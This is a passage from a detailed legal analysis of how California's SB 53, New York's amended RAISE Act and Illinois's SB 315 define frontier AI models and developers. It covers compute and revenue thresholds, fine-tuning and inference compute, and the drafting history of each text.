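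New York appears to have carefully chosen which six findings to leave out. Two concern California's expert working group and its report, one praises whistleblower protections, which S8828 lacks, and one is a general statement about balancing benefits and risks. In the other two, California's legislature says it wants to spare smaller companies but admits that their models may become dangerous. New York copied the thresholds without this acknowledgement of their limits.

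Hochul has said that the law builds on California's framework, so the findings only confirm this. They are more useful as a benchmark for the other cases, because they show that a legislature copying directly from another's statute can reproduce long passages word for word and in the same order, including the source's local examples. SB 53 shares much less wording with Parliament's definition, which makes it more plausible that the wording passed through an intermediate text.

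### What the replacement covers

The new definitions widened the law in some respects and narrowed it in others. The table applies the old and new texts to five invented companies that offer their models in New York. "Basic duties" are those of every frontier developer: to produce transparency reports, report incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

| Company's revenue | Model | June 2025 text | Amended text |
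|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | General model, 3 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | All duties | Basic duties |
| $2 billion | General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, $80 million | No duties | All duties |
| $2 billion | Protein model, 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million | All duties | Probably none |
| $2 billion | Small model distilled from the company's own frontier model, 8 × 10^24 operations, $8 million | Duties extend to the small model | They do not |
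| $2 billion | General model, 8 × 10^25 operations, then 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, $120 million in all | Unclear | All duties |

Under the June text, the first company's spending on training would have made it a large developer. Because of the revenue test, it doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. The test also determines which companies the Attorney General can fine under the act, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company must still report a serious incident within 72 hours, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

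The second company trained its model after computing had become cheaper, so the June text would have excluded it, but the amended text covers it. Dropping the cost test therefore makes the law broader as prices fall. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment narrows the class of large frontier developers. That is true of companies that spend heavily and have little revenue, but not of high-revenue companies that train models cheaply.

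**Type of model.** The new law doesn't cover the third company's model because a frontier model must now be a foundation model. It covers the fourth company's distilled model only if that model passes 10^26 operations by itself, because the new law has no distillation clause.

The June text did not specify whether reinforcement learning after the main run counted toward 10^26 operations, and its cost test covered only the final training run. A lawyer for the fifth company could have argued that neither stage was large enough on its own. That argument fails under the sentence New York borrowed from California, which counts later training toward the total.

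Under the June text, a buyer that acquired all the intellectual property rights to a frontier model became the responsible developer. The amended act has no such rule and defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model, so a buyer that does no training of its own seems to fall outside the definition.

The meaning of "deploy" also changed. In June it included a developer's own use of its model, and now it means making the model available to others. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold therefore does not have to publish a transparency report if it keeps its model in-house.

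### Where New York's scope differs from California's

New York's territorial limit was already in the June text. It probably excludes very few models, since a chatbot that people use in New York is operating there. The limit may be most useful for defending the law in court. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine, judges can strike down state laws that unduly burden trade between states, and both MultiState and the Future of Privacy Forum think the limit could help New York against such a challenge. The difference from California may be smaller than it looks, because California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, as Cooley points out.

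The June exemption for accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research also survived, but it now applies only to those in New York. The drafters added an exemption for Empire AI, a research consortium that the state helps to fund. Few universities could pay for 10^26 operations, so neither exemption is likely to matter soon.

The definition of "person" is a third provision that New York kept from the June version, and Gluck's list of differences in scope omits it. Only a person can be a frontier developer, and the definition extends only to "nongovernmental" organisations, so a government agency that trained its own model would not be covered.

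New York did not copy California's procedure for reviewing the definitions, which includes a list of criteria and an instruction to align with federal law. Instead, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act. The office can also make rules to implement the act, perhaps including rules that explain what counts as a "broad data set". But the thresholds are in the statute, and the act gives the office no express power to change them.

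The same office, called DIGIT, will publish a list of the large frontier developers registered with it. California's act requires no such list, so this may be the first official record of which companies consider themselves covered by the shared definition. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November 2026 and that companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) names the office's first full-time employee as Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company.

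### The reasons for alignment and the objections

Hochul gave two reasons for the changes. One was that the June bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This may explain why she wanted more detailed duties, but it doesn't explain the new definitions well, because the June definition of a frontier model relied mostly on numbers, whereas California's adds three loosely worded conditions.

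Her other reason fits the definitions better. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act. Technology lobbyists had similarly argued during the negotiations that uniform state laws would give the industry certainty. After the signing, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step away from "patchwork policy" and toward clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states.

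The sponsors had wanted to keep compute cost as the test for which companies the law covers. City & State gives two arguments for this. A revenue test misses the many AI developers that raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and a cost test would also have reached developers in countries such as China, which generally have lower revenues. The second argument is weaker, because the June text would have covered a Chinese developer only if it had spent more than $100 million on a final training run, or had distilled enough models to reach that total, so one that trained cheaply would have escaped both tests. Revenue is also more practical, because accountants already calculate it, whereas each developer would have assessed its own compute cost.

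The sponsors also lost a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They won back provisions on duties and oversight, namely the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (California allows 15 days), a requirement to describe safety measures "in detail", and the new office. Gounardes said that technology and venture capital interests had tried "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us" and called the result the strongest law in the country. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The sponsors did not recover the cost test or the clause on distillation, which both concerned which models the law covers.

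## Illinois, other states and Congress in 2026

Illinois became the third state to adopt California's definitions when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have another year before they must publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The Illinois Senate Republicans' notice *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modeled on the laws of California and New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds that the act closely follows those states' definitions and thresholds.

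### SB 315's definitions beside California's

The table compares the enacted Illinois text with the copy of SB 53 in AGORA.

| Term | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Three conditions, on data, generality and tasks | Same, word for word |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, counting later training | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including affiliates | Same |
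| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed dangers | Same |
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power | "Trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model with enough computing power |
| Exclusion from "deploy" | Access mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model | Access mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it |
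| Artificial intelligence model | Defined in full | Not defined, but "artificial intelligence" is, by reference to another statute |
| Person | Not defined in this list | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations |

The Illinois drafters cut California's definition of "frontier developer" from 46 words to 28, removing "intends to use", among other words. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and has completed 2 × 10^25. California already counts it as a frontier developer because it intends to use enough computing power. In Illinois, the company could argue that it has not yet used enough, and that no frontier model exists until one "was trained" above the threshold. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the word "initiates" with almost no effect.

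Illinois also changed California's definition from a person who "has trained" a frontier model to one who "trains" it. A company that finished its only large training run before 2027 might therefore claim to be outside the act, though this reading would defeat much of the law's purpose, because many of the act's duties, such as reporting incidents, concern models already in use.

A frontier developer must issue a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Adding "researching" to the exclusion from "deploy" lets a company give outside scientists an unreleased model to study without triggering that duty. California's text may often lead to the same result, because much research on a model is also evaluation. The "researching" exclusion covers only research on the model itself, so it would not apply to a chemistry department that uses the model in its own experiments.

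Illinois's definition of "person" probably came from New York. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's first version of the Illinois act, in February 2026, did not define the term. Hochul signed New York's amended law in March, and by May Edly-Allen's text had a definition that, like New York's, covers only nongovernmental organisations. She did not adopt New York's exemption for universities, so a private university that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer in Illinois.

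SB 315 also contains New York's phrase "in whole or in part". New York uses it to limit its whole act to models with a connection to the state, while SB 315 uses it only in the section that requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. SB 315's other duties have no express territorial limit.

### Identical conditions, different underlying definitions

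California and Illinois both define a foundation model as "an artificial intelligence model" that meets the same three conditions, but they define "artificial intelligence model" differently.

SB 53 defines an artificial intelligence model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". SB 315 does not define the term, which leaves "model" to ordinary usage. It takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from Illinois's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act*, a law about digital replicas of people. That act defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and does not mention autonomy in the definition.

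Every large language model on the market satisfies both definitions, so the difference has little effect on which models the laws cover today. It could matter more when a company changes a product. If a developer connected an existing frontier model to a web search tool without retraining it, a California regulator could argue that this substantially modified the model and required a new transparency report, because California defines a model as a system. An Illinois court would more likely start with what engineers mean by a model, which is the trained network, and adding a search tool doesn't change that network.

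The cross-reference also ties the frontier law to a statute that legislators may amend for unrelated reasons. If performers' unions persuaded them to narrow the definition of "artificial intelligence" in the law on digital replicas, the change could also narrow SB 315, depending on whether courts read the reference as including later amendments. California's drafters avoided this risk by writing out their definition, but they will have to amend it separately if they want their AI laws to stay consistent.

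### The deleted sentences on modified models

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, SB 315 dated from January 2025 and had been stalled for more than a year when the Senate took it up again in May 2026. Edly-Allen filed four amendments within eleven days. The second, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), replaced the bill's whole text on 19 May and included two sentences that the enacted definition of "frontier developer" omits.

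The first sentence excluded a model's original developer once someone unaffiliated with that developer made "a modified or derivative version". The second made whoever modified the model a frontier developer if they met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

The exclusion was presumably meant to keep the original developer from being responsible for what outsiders did to its model. But the first sentence did not limit the exclusion to the modified version. Read literally, it would have removed a company from the definition as soon as an outsider fine-tuned its model. A company that published its model's weights could have expected that within hours. It would then have had no duties under the act, even for the original model, unless it had trained another one.

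The bill no longer contained the sentences when the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May. The drafters may have noticed the loophole, or the parties may have failed to agree on who should be responsible for modified models. The House approved the bill by 110 to 0 on 27 May. The enacted text, like California's, has no express rule for dividing responsibility between a model's original developer and a company that modifies it.

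### The competing Illinois bills

Illinois legislators considered several other definitions before they settled on California's.

| Text | Class of model | Threshold for the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|
| HB 3506, February 2025 | Foundation models, in wording close to Executive Order 14110 | One model that cost at least $100 million in computing power |
| HB 3506, amendment of March 2025 | Foundation models, in wording close to Parliament's | One model that cost at least $5 million, and at least $100 million on all models in 12 months |
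| SB 3261 and HB 4705, 2026 | Foundation models, as in California | More than 10^26 operations and revenue of at least $500 million |
| SB 3312, February 2026 | As in California | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| SB 3444, February 2026 | Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations or a cost above $100 million |
| SB 315, as enacted | As in California | As in SB 3312 |

In SB 3444, crossing the threshold would have given a developer access to protection from liability. In the other bills, it imposed duties.

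#### SB 3312, the near-copy

Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), on 3 February 2026. It had the same title as the enacted law, and its text was California's SB 53 with Illinois names. CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, became ILCompute, which was to be part of the University of Illinois if possible. The bill also copied California's definition of "frontier developer", including the words "intends to use".

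One clause shows that the Illinois bill copied from California's SB 53. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting scheme even if that scheme does not require reports to the state. The Illinois bill repeated this clause and kept the phrase "to the State of California". SB 315 has "to the State of Illinois" instead.

SB 3312 also copied California's yearly review of the definitions, including its five criteria and its instruction to align with federal law. SB 315 copied the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no such review. Instead, from 2029, the state's emergency management agency will write an annual report that may recommend updates to the act.

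A House bill, HB 4799, went further than SB 3312 by also taking the title of California's law, SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), the legislature's summary of the bill, gives that title as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Both Illinois bills exempt incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. This provision was also adapted from SB 53, which exempts the same reports from California's equivalent law, although *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites both bills as examples of "unique additions" because of it.

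The Senate returned SB 3312 to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after it passed SB 315, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). HB 4799 had gone to the House Rules Committee in February.

#### SB 3261 and HB 4705, a mixture of two states' laws

Illinois bill SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, used California's definitions but took its university exemption and its rule on buyers of frontier models from New York's original RAISE Act. New York was repealing the rule on buyers around the time Illinois legislators were proposing it.

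The bill's findings also follow California's, with one local change to the list of AI's benefits, where agriculture replaces wildfire forecasting and prevention. New York's drafters had kept the wildfire item.

The bill would have added rules for chatbots that children were likely to use. These rules used the term "foundation model" without the compute threshold, so that they would cover models of any size. A "large chatbot provider" needed only $25 million in annual revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users. However, the definition of "child safety risk" covered only a "frontier developer's foundation model" in a chatbot that the developer itself operated. A company that ran a popular chatbot but had never trained a frontier model would have had to publish a plan for managing child safety risks, even though its chatbot could not, by definition, present any. The drafters had evidently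 reused a term from California's law in a part of the bill that was meant to cover other companies.

HB 4705, the House version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have let the Attorney General update the definitions by rule from 2028. It copied California's criteria for reviewing the definitions and added the thresholds in other states' similar laws as another criterion. It is the only Illinois text with a procedure for updating its definitions to keep up with changes in the states it copied from. SB 315 contains neither this procedure nor HB 4705's chatbot rules, although HB 4705's sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, later led SB 315 through the House.

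#### SB 3444, the main alternative

Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), did not follow California's structure. It had no category of foundation models and used none of Parliament's wording. It defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations, such as integer or floating-point operations", or with a compute cost above $100 million.

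The phrase "computational operations" and the cost figure both match New York's original text, but that text required a model to pass both tests, while Cunningham's bill required only one. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million, or with 8 × 10^25 operations for $120 million, would have met Cunningham's definition but not New York's first one.

A company might welcome such a wide definition because the bill would have protected the developers it covered. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would not have been liable for critical harms that its frontier model caused, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. Legislators had designed the wording to identify which developers to regulate, and the bill would have used it to determine who could qualify for this protection.

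OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in April 2026. According to a news report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a post on an Illinois politics site, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, considered the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The same report said OpenAI appeared to be backing away from the bill by mid-May. The bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Cunningham became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315 the following week.

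### An earlier American text with Parliament's wording

HB 3506 never left the Illinois House, but its two versions help explain how the European Parliament's wording reached American law. Didech's original bill of February 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, defined a foundation model much as Biden's executive order had, but without the order's conditions on size and danger. On 18 March he filed the *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which kept the bill's condition on data and replaced its other two conditions with Parliament's.

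| Text | Data | Second condition | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's definition, June 2023 | "broad data at scale" | "designed for generality of output" | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "broad data" | "generally uses self-supervision" | "applicable across a wide range of contexts" |
| HB 3506, February 2025 | "a broad data set" | "uses self-supervision in the training process" | "applicable across a wide range of contexts" |
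| HB 3506, amendment of March 2025 | "a broad data set" | "designed for generality of output" | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Michigan HB 4668, June 2025 | "a broad data set" | "designed for generality of output" | "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| SB 53, September 2025 | "a broad data set" | "designed for generality of output" | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |

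The Illinois drafts suggest that SB 53's definition of "foundation model" may mix European and American sources, even before the compute threshold is added. It looks like a light edit when compared only with Parliament's definition. In Illinois, the definition already included the words "a broad data set" when it followed Biden's order, which does not have "at scale". Only the second and third conditions then came from Parliament. SB 53's definition is the same kind of mixture only if California's text developed in the same way.

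There is good evidence that the Illinois and California bills are related. The original HB 3506 lists four dangers (weapons, cyberattacks, crimes with limited human intervention, and evading control) that also appear in the March 2025 version of California's SB 53. Both bills defined a developer by a single model that had cost at least $100 million in computing power. The original HB 3506 also mentions "covered models and covered model derivatives" in its definition of "employee". These terms come from SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, and HB 3506 does not define them or use them elsewhere. Didech's amendment removed them.

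It is less clear which state adopted Parliament's conditions first. SB 53 had them by 8 July 2025 and may have had them months earlier. The Illinois amendment keeps the European wording "can be adapted" where California has "adaptable", so SB 53 as enacted probably isn't its source. The source could be an earlier draft of SB 53, or a model bill that an advocacy group offered to legislators in several states, which would also explain the similar text in Michigan. HB 3506 returned to the House Rules Committee on 11 April 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025).

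### Michigan and other states

Representative Sarah Lightner introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) on 24 June 2025. It shares the three conditions with the amended HB 3506, along with much of its structure and detailed wording. For example, both bills require developers to explain how they test whether a model could be "executed with increased computational resources". IAPP describes Michigan as following the lead of California and New York, but Lightner introduced her bill three months before Newsom signed SB 53. She must have used a draft, a model bill or the Illinois text.

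Michigan's bill has no compute threshold. A "large developer" must have developed a foundation model that cost at least $5 million in computing power and spent at least $100 million on foundation models in the preceding 12 months. The amended HB 3506 uses the same figures. A company that trained twenty $5 million models in a year would therefore be a large developer, even if none of the models came near 10^26 operations. In that case, the definitions California later enacted would not cover the company, whatever its revenue.

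The bill has made little progress. It began in the House Judiciary Committee and moved to the Committee on Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026, according to *HB 4668* (2025) on the legislative tracker LegiList.

According to IAPP, Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces the text of California's law, and Nebraska's LB 1083, Tennessee's HB 1898 and Utah's HB 286 are among the bills that go further. The Utah bill, Representative Doug Fiefia's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), concerned transparency and whistleblower protections for frontier models. None of these states had enacted a law on the Californian pattern by July 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state to do so.

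*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports signs of an emerging consensus in the state bills. It cites the three enacted laws and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, all of which require developers to publish safety frameworks. But these texts were not written independently. California, Illinois and Michigan were drawing on overlapping drafts by the summer of 2025, and New York and Massachusetts then borrowed California's finished text. The agreement shows that legislators in several states found the same approach acceptable, but it is much weaker evidence that they had separately considered whether "generality of output" or 10^26 operations was the right test.

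Tests based on the cost of training appeared in Illinois, Michigan and New York, but none is in force. The reference to self-supervision disappeared from the Illinois text after a few weeks. The wording that California enacted spread instead, although other legislators had proposed nearly the same three conditions before Newsom signed SB 53.

### Federal texts

Congress has not enacted its own definition. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft on frontier AI. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a mid-June overview by the law firm Goodwin, describes Congress as only beginning to debate a bipartisan law. State legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills at the time. Another draft, which Anthropic had circulated in Congress, became public in October.

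Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that members of both chambers introduced stricter bills in July that would require developers to test models before deployment and to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. Among the federal bills of 2026, Representative Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act is clearly linked to the state laws by its wording, which combines conditions from Biden's order with the phrase "designed for generality of output".

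If Congress enacted a definition that differed from a state's, both could remain in force as long as developers could comply with both statutes and Congress had not indicated that it wanted only one set of rules. To displace state laws reliably, Congress would need an express preemption clause. The scope of that clause would matter more than the wording of the federal definition. For instance, if the clause overrode only state laws about models that the federal act covered, states could still regulate other models.

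Federal action would affect the state texts differently. SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. SB 315 has no such clause. It lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but a company must still use the Illinois definitions to determine whether the act applies to it. In California, a new federal definition would affect only the yearly recommendations to the Legislature.

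Unlike Congress and the states, President Trump's administration leaves the choice of covered models to an official. Under a 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The director can include a small but dangerous model, or leave out a large and harmless one, without waiting for anyone to amend a threshold. But a company cannot work out from a published number whether its next model will be covered.

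The new order cannot repeal or amend a state statute, so the definitions in California, New York and Illinois remain in force. It also gives state drafters little to copy. Biden's order contained a list of conditions and a number that a legislature could put straight into a bill, but a state that imitated the new order would need an official with comparable expertise and access to classified information.

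The administration was also discussing voluntary rules for companies. Tech Policy Press cites a Financial Times report of 1 July that the White House was in "advanced talks" with frontier developers about safety and security standards for new models. Later that month, the administration was reportedly considering a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

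## Which drafting defects the copies carried, repaired or added

California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions, so most flaws in California's wording now appear in all three laws. Some came from Biden's order or Parliament's draft. Drafters repaired other flaws as they copied the text, and created new ones when they left out a rule or shortened a sentence.

| Problem | Origin | What later drafters did |
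|---|---|---|
| No rule on whether later training counts | Executive Order 14110 | California added a rule, and New York and Illinois copied it |
| No clear rule on abandoned runs or synthetic data, and none on computation during use | Executive Order 14110 | Left the problem in place |
| Unclear status of a company that fine-tunes another's model | SB 53, whose drafters dropped SB 1047's rule | Illinois made the wording less clear |
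| Distilled models fall below the threshold | Executive Order 14110 | New York closed the gap in June 2025, then reopened it by adopting California's text |
| "Designed for generality of output" depends on intention | Parliament's definition | EU negotiators removed the phrase, but the states copied the old version |
| Specialised biological models fall outside the law | SB 1047, whose drafters left out the order's lower threshold | The states kept the gap and added another obstacle |
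| A fixed number goes out of date | The order's default figure | California requires a yearly review of the definitions, but New York and Illinois require only general reports |

### Counting the operations

The engineers' estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, follows from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition). It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

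6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is 4% below the threshold of 10^26. Suppose the developer then spends 0.6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning:

9.6 × 10^25 + 0.6 × 10^25 = 1.02 × 10^26

Whether the model has passed the threshold depends on the text.

| Text | Rule on later training | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | None | Unclear |
| SB 1047, as passed | A separate threshold, only for fine-tuning a model that is already covered | Probably not |
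| New York, June 2025 | None | Unclear |
| SB 53, New York's amended act and Illinois's SB 315 | Later training counts toward the total | Yes |

The order's defect may have been small in practice. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, assumes the order's total included training after the main run. California's drafters removed the doubt about whether such training counts, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the Californian figure as covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

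This repair has become more valuable as developers have changed how they train models. A law that counted only pretraining, the main run on a large body of text, would have covered a shrinking share of training compute. Epoch AI reports that pretraining once took 90–99% of that compute. By 2025, compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

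But a simple total counts every operation equally. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, but the extra training likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The gain does not come from training alone, because o1-high also spent more time on each question. Still, the comparison suggests that two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

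Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the question of which compute should count for these models. If only a tenth of the 400 billion parameters in the example were active at a time, the original run would take about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The state laws handle this reasonably well because they count operations, which gives the lower figure. The order's minimum of "tens of billions of parameters" was less clear, since it could refer to all the parameters or only the active ones. The states did not copy that minimum, so they avoided the ambiguity.

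Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny, arguing that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Early measurement is a real advantage because companies budget for computation before they train. California's repair weakens this advantage slightly, since a developer may not know at the start how much reinforcement learning it will add. Verification depends on access to the developer's records, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute they used.

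### Abandoned runs, synthetic data and computation during use

California's total includes computing for "the original training run", but the act does not define a run. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations on a run that becomes unstable, discards the result, and starts again from scratch, using 8 × 10^25. The two attempts together exceed 10^26, though the finished model uses nothing from the first. The better reading is probably that the failed attempt does not count, because the act measures the computation that trained a particular model. The answer is harder if the developer restarts from a copy saved halfway through the failed run, because the finished model then keeps some of the earlier work.

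Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the whole pretraining budget, an unusually high share, according to Epoch AI. The essay says the AI Act counts this computation and Biden's order did not. California's phrase "computing for the original training run" could support either approach. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another quarter of that for synthetic data, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would exceed California's 10^26 threshold only if the synthetic data counted.

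Reinforcement learning often needs a separate reward model to score the main model's attempts. Epoch AI says regulators' metrics leave out the computation behind reward models. SB 53 may cover some of it, because the act includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, and developers train reward models for that purpose. The computation used to generate the main model's attempts should count for the same reason, although engineers would classify it as inference, which means running a model to produce output.

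SB 53 measures how a model "was trained", so it does not count the computation a developer uses to answer users. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the existing threshold regimes do not address inference, and calls this a loophole. In his example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons for longer before it responds. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a measured case.

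Drafters could not fix this by adding all computation during use (inference) to the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in measures of performance and cites a reported ratio of about four operations in inference for every one in training. At that ratio, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would reach a combined total of 10^26 just because many people used it. Its developer could not know before release when that would happen. Computation per answer would be a better guide to ability, but users can often change it from one request to the next.

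A regulator could instead place duties on the companies that run models. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules while a model is in use, and found 15 already use technology in commercial production. He rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Fine-tuning another company's frontier model

Suppose a retailer downloads a frontier model with 400 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 200,000 tokens of customer-service conversations. The fine-tuning takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations by the usual estimate, or roughly one 200-millionth of the threshold. If this makes the retailer a frontier developer and its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In Illinois, it must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

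Sources disagree on whether California's statute, SB 53, covers a company that fine-tunes a model someone else trained. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute "seems to say yes", because the computation total includes the original training. His example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control from before the bill passed, argues that it covers only a company that has itself used the required amount of computation. A reader asked in a comment why the original run would not count for someone who fine-tunes the model.

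The disagreement arises because the act uses the total in two definitions. In AGORA's copy of the act, the definition of "frontier model" counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so the retailer's version is probably a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model and, in doing so, "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The retailer used only 4.8 × 10^17 operations.

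If the original developer's computation also counted as the retailer's, the words about what the person "has used" would add almost nothing, because nearly everyone who trained a frontier model would satisfy them. Courts usually avoid readings that leave words without effect, so the newsletter's reading is stronger in California, though no court has ruled on it. Curl's argument relies on the total and does not address those words.

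#### How Illinois lost California's wording

Illinois's definition is less clear, and the bill's amendments, published by the Illinois General Assembly, show how this happened. The version Senator Edly-Allen filed on 11 May 2026 repeats California's definition of "frontier developer" almost word for word. Her next amendment, dated 19 May, replaced it with a shorter definition: a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of that model. The same amendment added the two sentences about modified and derivative models.

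Two days later, she filed an amendment that only deleted those two sentences, as the Illinois General Assembly text shows. She did not restore California's longer definition. The shorter wording and the deleted sentences were probably meant to work together, but the final act kept only the shorter wording.

"Computing power that meets the technical specifications" could mean the power that the retailer used or the model's total, including the original run. The argument about redundant words again favours the retailer, but less strongly, because Illinois's text never mentions what the person "has used". The deletion does not resolve the ambiguity either, because the deleted sentence on companies that modify models did not specify whose computation counted.

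| Original developer's computation | Second company's computation | Is the second company a frontier developer in California? | In Illinois? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^17 | Probably not | Probably not, but less clear |
| 7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Probably not | Unclear |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle case, the finished model took a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, but neither company alone has used 10^26. On the stronger reading of California's text, a frontier model can exist without a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report for it. Illinois offers a partial remedy because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the model together might count as one developer. But a company that only downloaded the other's published weights would not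 be acting in concert with it.

Companies already do heavy further training on other developers' models. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, took the open model Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on data that emphasised code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the compute went to Cursor's own training. If that share covers the base model's training too, a later model with the same proportions would pass the 10^26 threshold in total before Cursor's own part did, which would happen when the total was about 1.18 × 10^26. That gap is narrow, but it would be much wider for a company that contributed only half the computation.

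#### Possible repairs

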